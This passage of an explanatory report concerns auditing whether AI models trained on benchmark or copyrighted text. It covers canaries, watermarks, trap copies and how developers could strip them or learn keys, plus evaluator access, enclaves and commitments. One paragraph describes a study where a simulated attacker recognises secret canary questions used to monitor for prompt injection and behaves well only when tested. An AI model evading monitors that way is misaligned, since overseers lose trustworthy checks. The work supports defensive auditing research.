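With four evenly spread replacements, the longest shared passage averages 41 tokens, so a program that looks for repeated passages of 50 tokens would usually miss the traps. However, the replacements also lower the auditor's AUC from 0.90 to 0.86. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, ten versions of a trap were easier to detect than one exact copy.

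#### How much is a near-copy worth?

The absolute values depend heavily on the training setup. These experiments all used fine-tuning, and their AUCs are much higher than those from CroissantLLM's pretraining. The journal version, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), therefore uses a relative measure, ρ, which is the number of exact copies that would have had the same effect, divided by the number of near-copies. If ten near-copies are as easy to detect as six exact ones, ρ is 0.6.

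They measured ρ by continuing the pretraining of four small models from different developers. Near-copies with 10% of their tokens replaced had a ρ of 0.60 to 0.65 in the two models for which they give exact figures. With half of the tokens replaced, ρ was still 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting tokens reduced ρ less than replacing them. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, putting ten random tokens after every 20 tokens of the trap gave a ρ of 0.70, whereas scattering the 20-token pieces across the training data gave 0.48. So the model learned something about how the pieces fit together, despite the noise between them.

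The models mostly memorized shared tokens rather than shared meaning. Replacements that preserved the meaning worked only marginally better than those that didn't, and paraphrases seemed to help mainly through the words they shared with the original. This helps an auditor who only needs the marked text to survive deduplication, since small changes keep most of the words, but it hurts the auditor if the developer rewrites the text completely.

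*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may change with scale. It reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If that's right, differently worded copies of a trap could reinforce each other more in a large model than in the small ones Shilov and colleagues tested. But large developers would also have a better reason to remove such copies.

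#### Can developers remove near-copies too?

Developers could deduplicate more aggressively, but near-copies are common in ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies with up to 10% of the tokens edited, and more than 20,000 with up to half edited. Stricter filtering could remove valuable training data and make models worse, according to *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), a news release from Imperial College London, where the researchers work.

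These experiments show that traps can survive routine data cleaning, but not that they can survive a developer that is looking for them. Shilov and colleagues concede that an "informed and motivated adversary" might be able to remove traps with techniques aimed at them. This seems right, because ten versions of the same nonsense passage in one book still share most of their words, and real authors don't write that way.

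### Rewriting all of the data

Deduplication leaves the wording of the surviving copy intact, but rewriting changes the wording, which is where a watermark is. A developer can rewrite the text without knowing that it is marked, and may do so for an innocent reason.

Developers now commonly use language models to rewrite web pages as training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind Nemotron-CC, a large pretraining dataset, rephrased two trillion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues also released FinePhrase, a dataset with 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes another rewriting method, which a company used in preparing 7 trillion tokens of training data for a commercial model.

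Auditors watermark existing text by having a model paraphrase it one sentence or paragraph at a time, with a secret key influencing the choice of words, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes. A developer that rewrites its data does the same thing without the key, so the key does not influence its model's wording.

#### How much of the mark survives?

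Two experiments measured how often a detector still recognises a marked text after another model has paraphrased it. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detector recognised 35% of the paraphrased texts from one marked model and 57% from another, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts. *OpenMarkX* (2025) used 200-token passages and a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rates for the two watermarks tested were 25% and 32% after one paraphrase, and 12% and 17% after three.

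These figures don't translate directly to contamination tests. They measure detection of a mark in a short text, whereas an auditor of a model pools evidence from a whole benchmark, so even a weak remnant of the mark might be detectable. But the model learns only part of whatever mark remains in its training text.

Rewriting the marked text can greatly increase the number of tokens an auditor needs to detect the watermark. Suppose a model trained on the original text predicts green tokens 55% of the time, which gives a z of 3.2 over 1,000 tokens. If rewriting cuts the excess over 50% to a third of its size, the green share falls to about 51.7%, and the auditor needs nine times as many tokens for the same z, which may be more than a small benchmark contains.

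When test questions are reworded, the benefit of training on them may survive much better than the watermark. A well-reworded question still has the same answer, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded duplicates can raise scores. An auditor could therefore find an inflated score and no detectable watermark, even if the developer never intended to hide anything.

Other marks may survive rewriting better or worse. DyePack's planted wrong answers could survive if the rewriting model doesn't change them, but the test also depends on the phrases that go with them. The model might copy a random string exactly or drop it, depending on its instructions.

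#### The cost in computation

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, give a formula for the cost of training a model when part of its data is rewritten. They count arithmetic operations:

cost = 6*ND* + 4*MRD*

Here the new model has *N* parameters, the rewriting model has *M* parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *R* is the fraction of those tokens that the rewriting model wrote. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Rewriting takes two operations per parameter to read each original token and two more to write each new one.

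If a developer rewrites everything, *R* is 1 and the extra cost relative to training is 2*M*/(3*N*). With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter (*M*), that's 67% for a model of the same size (*N*) and about 5% for a 22-billion-parameter model. Real costs could be higher, because the formula assumes that the new text is as long as the old and that the hardware writes text as efficiently as it reads it.

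The rewriter doesn't have to be large, either. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on text from rewriters of different sizes and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The average was 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. A 4-billion-parameter rewriter did better only with a complicated prompt that asked it to plan first. For developers of large models, then, the computation required isn't much of an obstacle.

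#### The cost in quality

Whether rewriting everything makes a model worse depends on the kind of text. Roberts and colleagues trained four models of the same size on the same number of tokens, with 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% of the tokens rewritten. The model with 32% best predicted a broad collection of mostly web text, using 0.983 bits to encode each byte, compared with 1.061 for the model with no rewritten text (lower is better). They estimate from their formula that the best share for this kind of text is around a third, even for larger training runs. They also cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who trained more than a thousand models and found that the best mixtures had about 30% rephrased text, while purely rephrased text did worse than natural text.

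The results for maths and code were different. When Roberts and colleagues went from no rewritten text to only rewritten text, the figure fell from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte for maths and from 1.04 to 0.53 for code. Part of the gain probably comes from the rewriter, which had trained on better maths and code than the web pages contained. Rewriting still helped, but less, when they started from a different web dataset.

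The style of rewriting matters too. Niklaus and colleagues compared mixtures of half rewritten and half original text with a good collection of ordinary web text. The ordinary text led to a score of 13.8. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia led to a slightly lower score of 13.1, but turning them into tables with a question and answer led to 14.8, and turning them into maths problems with worked solutions led to 15.3. *BeyondWeb* likewise warns that naive methods can help little or even do some harm.

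A developer that cares only about quality would probably leave about two thirds of its general web text in the original wording, along with any marks in it. That's fairly reassuring for newspapers but less so for benchmark authors, because many benchmarks test maths and code, and the kinds of rewriting that help most also change the text most.

Rewriting can also spoil the answers, as it seems to have done for some of the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B rewrote. A much smaller rewriter would probably do worse, so an evasive developer would lose some of the advantage it was trying to keep.

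*Watermark Basins* reports that further training on clean text also makes a mark's trace harder to detect from a model's answers, though the trace remains in the weights and is easy to find there. Storing the weights less precisely, deleting some of them and training further with reinforcement learning all left the mark detectable. The researchers think a developer would struggle to remove the trace from the weights without the key.

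### How evidence about a key builds up

The developer doesn't have the key, but it can look for patterns the key leaves in the text. How much it learns depends mainly on how many independent examples it sees.

Suppose authors choose "start" over "begin" half the time, and a mark raises this to 60%. Six cases of "start" in ten would surprise nobody, but 600 in 1,000 would be very unlikely without a mark. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change, the number of observations it needs is roughly

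*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² / 4*d*² ≈ 1.55/*d*²

where *d* is the change in frequency. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call power.

| Change in frequency | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | about 155 |
| 50% to 55% | about 620 |
| 50% to 51% | about 15,500 |

Halving the change a watermark makes to word probabilities quadruples the number of observations a developer needs to detect it. A weak mark is therefore easier for an auditor to keep secret, but it is also harder for a model to pick up. In a green-list watermark with δ = 2, a word that the model would otherwise choose half the time becomes 88% likely if it's green and its rival is red. About a dozen observations of that choice would be enough for a developer to notice the change.

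These numbers apply only if the developer already knows which choice to look at. If it has to check 10,000 candidates, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms even in unmarked text. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, it would need about 690 observations of each candidate instead of 155.

The auditor can use the key to sort every word choice into green or red and count each group. If 600 of 1,000 tokens are green, z is 6.3, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark even if each choice occurs only once. A developer without the key can't group the choices this way and sees only 1,000 different choices, each made once.

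#### One benchmark or many

A single benchmark contains a limited number of observations. Sander and colleagues found 47,000 distinct cases in ARC-Easy's 112,000 tokens using a two-token window, so the average case appeared only two or three times, far short of 155. Stock phrases appear more often, but each window in them has its own green list.

One release under one key leaks a limited amount of information, even if the developer analyses the benchmark for years. Collecting more copies from the web does not help if they are identical, because they contain the same word choices. Differently marked copies of the same questions can reveal more, because a developer can compare them.

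The window's length affects how quickly the key leaks. With no window, every use of a common word gives the developer evidence about the single green list. With a longer window, there are far more lists and fewer observations of each. But a longer window makes the mark more fragile, since rewriting any word in the window changes the green list. A longer window can also make detection harder when the text hasn't been rewritten. The new test in *Watermark Basins* detected 79% of the copied models when the window was one token long and 45% when it was three, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

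Reusing a key removes the limit. Suppose an author publishes a new set of questions every month, and in each set a certain window occurs 15 times and the key raises the chance of a particular word there from 50% to 60%. After the first release, the developer has 15 observations and can't conclude much. If the author keeps the same key, the developer passes 155 observations with the 11th release. Drawing a new key each month would limit the developer to 15 observations per key.

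Canaries also become easier to detect when they are reused. A developer may overlook a random string in one file, but has an obvious reason to investigate the same string if it appears in 12 otherwise different releases.

The keys that companies use to watermark a chatbot's answers are the most exposed. A competitor can choose its own questions and collect as many answers as it can pay for, all marked with the same key if the company never changes it. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have approximated such fixed keys from collected text. A benchmark author who uses each key for only one release gives a developer much less text from which to learn it.

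## What does running the test tell the developer?

A mark can stay hidden in a published benchmark for years. But to test a commercial model for it, the auditor has to send text to the developer's servers, and that text can reveal what the auditor is looking for.

### One test through an API

Suppose a researcher who created a watermarked science benchmark tests a commercial model in reading mode. The researcher sends the marked questions piece by piece, collects the model's next-token predictions and counts the green ones on their own computer. The developer can log the account, the time, every prompt and every reply. It doesn't see the key, the green lists or the p-value, because the researcher needs the key only for the count.

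After the test, the developer's log contains the whole marked benchmark. If the benchmark was already public, the developer learns little except that somebody is running the test. If it was private, the developer now has the questions, and exposing those is a bigger loss than exposing the mark.

A canary test exposes more. The auditor can't measure a model's loss on a string without sending the string.

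| Test | What the auditor sends | What a developer that holds the data can learn from its logs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank test on a canary | Every candidate string | Which string is the canary |
| DyePack | The altered questions | Which questions and phrases the author is checking |
| Green-list watermark, reading mode | The marked text | Which text the auditor is testing, but not the key |
| Word pairs | Thousands of requests for a quiz question | That somebody is running a test, but not the pairs |
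| Indirect data poisoning | The secret prompt and the start of the response | The prompt and most of the response |

Researchers have sent developers a lot of test data through ordinary benchmarking. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a paper on keeping benchmarks private, cites a survey of published evaluations. In 42% of the papers reviewed, researchers may have leaked data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because they used interfaces whose terms let the provider learn from conversations. OpenAI could have trained on a total of 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, according to the survey, but outsiders don't know how many, if any, it used.

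Logged queries can also make later tests misleading. If a developer trains its next model on logged prompts, that model learns the watermarked questions from the auditor's queries. A second test would correctly show that the model trained on the benchmark, but the auditor would have supplied the copy. A rank test is safer because, if the auditor sends every candidate string equally often, the next model trains on all of them equally and the logs give the planted string no advantage.

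### Why decoys don't hide the canary

The rank test seems to help hide the canary from the developer. To rank the canary among 1,024 strings, the auditor sends all 1,024, so a developer who sees only the queries has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing which one is the canary.

The developer also has the corpus, so it can search for all 1,024 strings. It will find only the planted one, because the auditor never published the others. Using a million candidates would give the auditor a better p-value but wouldn't change the search result. Publishing the decoys wouldn't help either, because the model would then train on them too, and the rank test compares the canary with strings the model hasn't trained on.

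Short canaries are slightly harder to tell apart from the decoys. If a corpus contained a billion different 12-digit numbers, each decoy would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them, so about one of the 1,023 decoys would appear by chance. But the developer could read both documents and would probably recognize the benchmark.

Decoys are still useful against an observer who doesn't have the training data. A cloud company that hosts another developer's open-weight model sees the queries but usually has no copy of the training corpus. Similarly, a developer that never collected the marked document will find none of the strings in its data, but it could keep the list of strings and search its next web crawl for them.

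The million alternative keys in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark test don't have this problem, because the auditor can try them all in private on one set of predictions. To test a canary, the auditor has to send every alternative through the model.

### What one test uses up

After running a rank test through an API, the auditor should assume that the developer knows the canary. A negative result on the developer's next model would then be weak evidence that the document wasn't in the training data, because the developer could have removed the string and kept the rest. The auditor can still use the canary to test other developers, as long as the auditor doesn't publish it and the first developer doesn't share it.

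If each test takes many canaries, an auditor who doesn't reuse them needs a large supply. In the CroissantLLM experiment, about 13 of the most detectable traps would have given a p-value of roughly 0.001. To get evidence of that strength on four successive models from one developer, without reusing a trap, an auditor would need about 52 marked books.

A watermark lasts longer because the queries don't reveal the key. The developer could still weaken the watermark by rewriting the questions before training on them.

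The evidence about the model already tested remains valid, because training ended before the auditor sent any queries and nothing the developer learned from them can have affected the weights. If the weights are public, anyone with the file can repeat the test years later, even after the auditor has revealed the canary. A closed model is harder to recheck because the developer can update or withdraw it. The auditor's saved replies may then be the only record, and a sceptic would have to trust that the auditor saved them honestly.

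### What published verdicts give away

An auditor who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no logs with the developer, but published results can still leak the secret.

If a publisher has marked one of 1,024 documents and will test any model a developer submits, the developer can find the marked document in ten tests. Each yes-or-no verdict gives at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve the number of possibilities. The developer can choose its models so that each verdict rules out half of the remaining documents, leaving 512 after the first test, 256 after the second, and only the marked document after the tenth.

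In practice, the developer would need more than ten verdicts. If each verdict had a 10% chance of being wrong, it would provide only about 0.53 bits of information, so the developer would need at least 19 verdicts on average. The developer would also have to train a separate model for each one. This is implausible if the models are large and the publisher runs the tests by hand, but less so if the models are small and an automated leaderboard runs the tests.

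The developer can learn far more from an exact p-value than from a pass-or-fail result. Suppose the auditor tests 1,024 candidates through the API and publishes a p-value of 37/1,024. The developer can compute the same losses from its logs, rank the strings, and identify the one in 37th place as the canary, without searching the corpus. If the auditor published only that the p-value was below 0.05, the developer would know that the canary was one of the top 51.

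#### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have a similar problem with holdout sets, which are data they set aside to check their conclusions. Each check reveals a little about the holdout set, and an analyst who adjusts a model after each check ends up fitting it to that set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No method can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. But when a simulated analyst used the holdout set to help choose 500 attributes and then tested the model on the same set, the reported accuracy was over 63%.

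Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average over the data, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway. The analyst learns only that they are close.
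4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so the analyst can't work out its exact value. With suitable settings, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that use some of the budget can grow only roughly with the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, names this as a limit of the method. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires.

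A second method in the same paper, SparseValidate, is closer to what an auditor does. It answers only yes or no, and it stops after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of yeses. Its guarantee depends on how many sequences of answers are possible. An auditor who gives 100 verdicts could produce 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. If the auditor stops after the first "contaminated" verdict, only 101 are possible, because either all 100 verdicts are negative or the positive one comes at one of 100 places.

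With 101 sequences, a developer can't reliably single out one document among 1,024, and at best can narrow them down to about ten on average. If the auditor allows two positive verdicts, the 5,051 possible sequences are more than enough. The budget therefore has to be very small to protect a secret with only 1,024 possibilities. A canary with a trillion possible values can stay secret through many more verdicts.

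The same count limits false accusations. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of flagging any particular clean model. That rate doesn't account for a developer who builds new clean models in light of earlier verdicts. According to the theorem by Dwork and colleagues, the probability of falsely flagging the next clean model is then at most the original rate times the number of possible verdict sequences, or about 0.5% here. They proved this for a randomly drawn holdout set, but the argument should carry over to a randomly drawn key. The bound doesn't guarantee that the test catches a model that did train on the marked text.

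#### The Ladder

Public leaderboards score many competitors, some of whom submit repeatedly. On Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, participants submitted predictions for test examples whose labels they couldn't see, and the leaderboard showed their scores to five decimal places. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. It compares each new score with the participant's previous best and publishes a rounded version only if the new score is better by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant can't learn from small fluctuations.

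Blum and Hardt prove that under the Ladder, the error in the best published score grows at most in proportion to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test examples. Under Kaggle's rules, an adversary could make the error grow with √*k*. If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, √*k* becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound rises by 26%.

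"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also simulates a participant who submits random guesses and then combines the ones that happened to score well. The combined submission was no better than chance on fresh data, but Kaggle's method gave it a clearly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was only slightly off. On 1,785 real submissions from a photo competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, so using it would have made little difference to honest participants.

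The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts, and a large developer could easily open many. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The Ladder protects the accuracy of scores but doesn't keep test items secret. An auditor could adopt its rule by announcing a new result only when the evidence against a developer became much stronger. That seems unfair, because a developer that had cleaned up its data would never get a better verdict.

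The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, has a simpler way to limit what developers learn from a test. In its 2025 contest, the live leaderboard showed scores on a "semi-private" set of tasks. Teams received their scores on the fully private set only once, after the contest had closed, and had to publish their solutions first, so they could not adjust a solution in response to its private score.

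### Testing without showing the marks

Rationing limits what a developer learns from results, but the developer can still see the queries. To hide them, the auditor has to change where the test runs or who can see it. Rajore and colleagues built a platform that supports five testing arrangements and timed three of them on Llama 2 7B. The table's time for local testing assumes the same hardware as their third-party test.

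| Arrangement | Whom the auditor must trust with the marks | Time per sample | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the auditor's computer | Nobody | About 0.053 seconds | Common, but only for downloadable models |
| Developer's API with a no-logging agreement | The developer | Normal API speed | ARC Prize uses it for leading commercial models |
| Third party that holds both model and test | The third party | 0.053 seconds | Evaluators now work inside two large developers, but don't hold the models |
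| Hardware enclave | The chip's manufacturer and the software in the enclave | 0.054 seconds | Tested with 7 billion parameters |
| Secure computation | Nobody, if both sides follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds | Tested with 7 billion parameters |

Running open weights locally is the easiest way to keep the marks from the developer. Everyone else has to trust that the auditor ran the test properly, at least until the auditor reveals the marks and others can repeat the test. The result also applies only to the published weights, which may differ from the version the developer offers its customers.

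#### Agreements not to log

ARC Prize tests models, including OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, by sending its semi-private tasks through commercial APIs. It requires every provider to sign an agreement not to retain the tasks, and it leaves web search off because a model's searches could leak the tasks onto the web.

ARC Prize acknowledges in its policy that there may be "limited leakage over time" despite the agreements, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. A separate private set goes only to a few trusted parties and never to commercial APIs, so the leading closed models get no score on it. For ARC-AGI-2, each of the two sets has 120 tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private one as theoretically free from leakage.

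ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on public tasks, which anyone can train on, and scores on semi-private ones. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This is a sensible warning sign but not proof, because the gap also narrows once models can solve nearly everything in both sets.

If a provider breaks the rules, ARC Prize can remove its results and bar it from future tests. Those penalties would hurt a company that advertises its scores, but somebody has to discover the violation first. An auditor could help detect violations by putting a secret canary in the semi-private tasks, as long as a later test of the canary didn't end up in the same provider's logs.

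#### Outside evaluators

A third party could hold the model and the marked text on its own computers and report only the result. This takes no special technology, but both sides have to trust the third party with something valuable. One way to handle such secrets is to sort information by confidentiality. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a policy with six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation.

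In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, but developers haven't handed over their models.

Anthropic put its pledge into practice in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

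OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the assessors and choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to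 deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Access to training data could be very useful for detecting contamination, because an evaluator could search the corpus for the marked document instead of inferring its presence from the model's behaviour. But the OpenAI assignments that ITPro describes concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not leaked benchmarks. And an evaluator who typed a secret canary into a search on the developer's hardware would probably reveal it to the developer.

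The disputes Reuters reports are mostly about the developers' secrets, which the companies fear could leak through published findings. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that evaluators need protection too, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust. An auditor with a secret canary may be worse off working on the developer's premises than using the developer's API through an anonymous account.

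#### Hardware enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the marked text, and only the enclave can decrypt them. It runs the test and releases the result.

Before sending anything, both sides need to know what software the chip is running, which they can check through remote attestation. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. Each side then checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program it agreed to.

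In the tests by Rajore and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 chip in confidential mode was about 1% slower with Llama 2 7B and 18% slower with BERT, a much smaller language model. Each test used one chip, so we can't tell from these figures how much a model spread over many chips would slow down.

Attestation also doesn't remove the need to read the code, because a program that secretly copies every prompt into its output would still get a valid signature. The developer might load a cleaner model than the one it sells. The enclave can report a hash of the weights, but outsiders can compare it with the commercial model's hash only if that model also runs in an enclave that reports it.

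#### Secure computation

Cryptography can remove the need for trusted hardware. In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the auditor each keep their own data and run the model jointly by exchanging messages that look random to the other side. Each learns only the agreed result, unless someone breaks the underlying cryptography. But both must know the model's architecture, which Anthropic doesn't allow even METR to see.

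Rajore and colleagues call the overhead "tractable". At the reported speeds, their test of Llama 2 7B on 5,153 short samples would have taken about 18 hours, compared with less than five minutes on an ordinary machine. The two computers would have exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 gigabytes per sample. A rank test with 1,024 candidates of similar length would take about three and a half hours and 40,000 gigabytes of traffic. A patient auditor could accept that for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a model many times larger would require much more time and traffic.

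The fastest systems, including the one that Rajore and colleagues used, also assume that both sides follow the protocol as written. That assumption is reasonable for two hospitals that want to compare data without sharing it, but much less so for a developer that the auditor suspects of training on the test. Protocols that don't rely on it are slower.

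## What do keyed and rotating schemes protect, and what do they cost?

An auditor who retires a canary after every API test will soon need dozens of them. Rotation uses even more, because the auditor replaces canaries or keys for each release or recipient, whether or not anybody has found the old ones. It's easier to guard one key and compute all the canaries and other keys from it than to update, back up and share a spreadsheet of them for years without leaking it.

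### Many canaries from one key

The usual tool is HMAC, a function that hashes a secret key together with a message:

1. Once, the auditor draws a random 256-bit master key and stores it offline.
2. For each file, the auditor writes a label such as "physics benchmark, release 7".
3. The auditor computes HMAC(master key, label). With the common SHA-256 hash, this gives 256 bits that look random, which the auditor turns into a 12-digit number, a choice of planted answers or the key for a watermark.
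4. To test a model years later, the auditor computes the same value again from the label.

Changing the label from "release 7" to "release 8" produces a canary unrelated to the previous one. A developer that finds the canary in release 7 therefore can't compute the next one, even if it knows the label and the method. It would need the master key, and there are too many possible keys to try.

The rank test requires canaries drawn at random, and strictly speaking, these no longer are. But no feasible computation without the master key can distinguish them from random draws, so in practice the p-value is as reliable as before.

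Anyone who obtains the master key can compute every canary, past and future. The auditor can limit the damage by deriving a separate key for each release and computing that release's canaries from it. A colleague who tests a model for release 7 then gets only that release's key, so leaking it exposes only that release's canaries.

### Letting other people check a mark

Anyone who can check an HMAC canary can also make one, because both tasks use the same key. If a newspaper gives its key to an expert witness to confirm a canary, the expert could also produce valid canaries for articles the newspaper never marked. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the canary's creator signs with a private key, and others check the signature with a public key that can't produce new ones.

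In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) built a system that can use either HMAC or Ed25519, a common signature scheme. It's meant for stolen or carelessly uploaded documents, not training data. An organisation hides identifiers in its files, and an AI company runs a filter that looks for them in uploads before its model reads the text. The company needs the organisation's secret key to check HMAC identifiers, but only its public key to check Ed25519 ones.

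The identifiers are encoded in unusual space characters, invisible characters and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. For decoy documents, a small language model can also encode an identifier in its choice of words. Every method survived ordinary handling and routine cleaning, and the best combination survived 97% of deliberate attacks. A badly chosen combination survived none, because its layers interfered with each other. Neither kind of check produced a false positive.

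Signatures need more space, though. An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, whereas an auditor could shorten an HMAC value to 64 bits and still leave a forger a negligible chance of guessing it. If each choice between two synonyms encodes one bit, the signature needs 512 such choices in the text instead of 64.

The bigger problem for contamination testing is that a developer with the public key can run the check on its own corpus and find every marked file. This is fine for a published canary, which is meant to help developers filter. A signature over the document's text would also stop people from copying the canary onto unrelated pages to get those pages filtered out, but the check would then fail on edited copies of the benchmark. A secret canary can't carry a signature that the developer can check. The auditor could sign the canary privately and publish the signature after the test, but that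 would show who signed it and not when.

### Secret questions with a recognisable form

A developer that can recognise a canary may not need to compute it. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this in live conversations. A server used HMAC to combine a secret key with the session's identifier and a rotation number, and the result determined a short factual question, such as "What is the capital of Japan?". The server asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro the question to check whether injected instructions had disturbed the model's answers.

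The experiment covered 1,950 sessions. In 800 of them, a simulated attacker without the key used simple rules to try to recognise the secret canary questions and behave well when one came up. One rule identified 38.5% to 46% of the canaries, depending on the model. A broader rule, which reacted to any short factual question, identified 57% to 60%. These figures don't count the ordinary questions that the rules would also have flagged, and an attacker in a busy chat would have many such false alarms. Leong calls the study exploratory, but the result isn't surprising.

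The key hid which question would come up in which session, but it didn't change what the questions looked like. Similarly, if an auditor adds a new hexadecimal string to files every month but always puts it alone on the last line, a developer that has seen one knows where to look for the next.

A key also can't add variety that the format doesn't have. If the server picks at random from 200 questions, an observer who sees one per session will have seen about 63% of them after 200 sessions and 95% after 600. By then, even a perfectly unpredictable schedule hides little.

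The scoring method also matters. Leong's scoring program gave 0.7 to any reply that wasn't correct, empty or a refusal, and raised an alarm only for scores below 0.5. Evasive replies such as "I need more context" therefore passed in all 150 GPT-5.1 sessions where the attacker tried to induce them, and in 80 of 100 Gemini sessions. Leong attributes this to the scoring, not the rotation.

#### Combining ordinary features

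An auditor can make a mark less conspicuous by building it from features that many ordinary documents have. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to trace AI agents to the accounts that run them. Suppose an agent keeps making scam calls. An investigator can work certain signals into a conversation with it, then ask the AI company to search its logs from those few minutes for a session that contains them.

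The signal can be an odd string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, but software that rewords incoming text may remove it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use combinations of properties, such as the topic and tone of a call, or the subject, layout and style of a web page. An agent can't easily ignore these properties, because it needs them to do its job. The investigator lists possible signals, secretly picks some, and looks for sessions that contain enough of the chosen ones.

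An investigator who picks six features from a list of 40 has about 3.8 million possible combinations to choose from. If each feature appears independently in a tenth of conversations, one conversation in a million has all six. Real features aren't independent (a complaint about a late parcel is likely to sound annoyed), so the investigator would have to measure how often the six occur together.

The scheme assumes that the AI company is honest and keeps the request secret from the agent's operator. If auditors suspect the company itself, they can't ask it to search and have to find the combination in the model's behaviour. The word-pair watermark by Huang and colleagues comes close to this, because each of its 250 pairs is ordinary and only the list is secret.

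### Committing to a secret in advance

So far the key has protected the auditor. The developer needs protection as well, because an auditor who can choose the canary after seeing the model can make almost any model look guilty. With a commitment, the auditor fixes the secret early without revealing it:

1. Before releasing the file, the auditor writes a record of the canary or key, the file's name, the scoring rule and the method for generating the alternatives.
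2. The auditor adds a salt, which is a random number of, say, 128 bits.
3. The auditor hashes the record and the salt together and publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as several independent web archives, before the developer trains the model.
4. After the test, the auditor publishes the record and the salt. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published hash.

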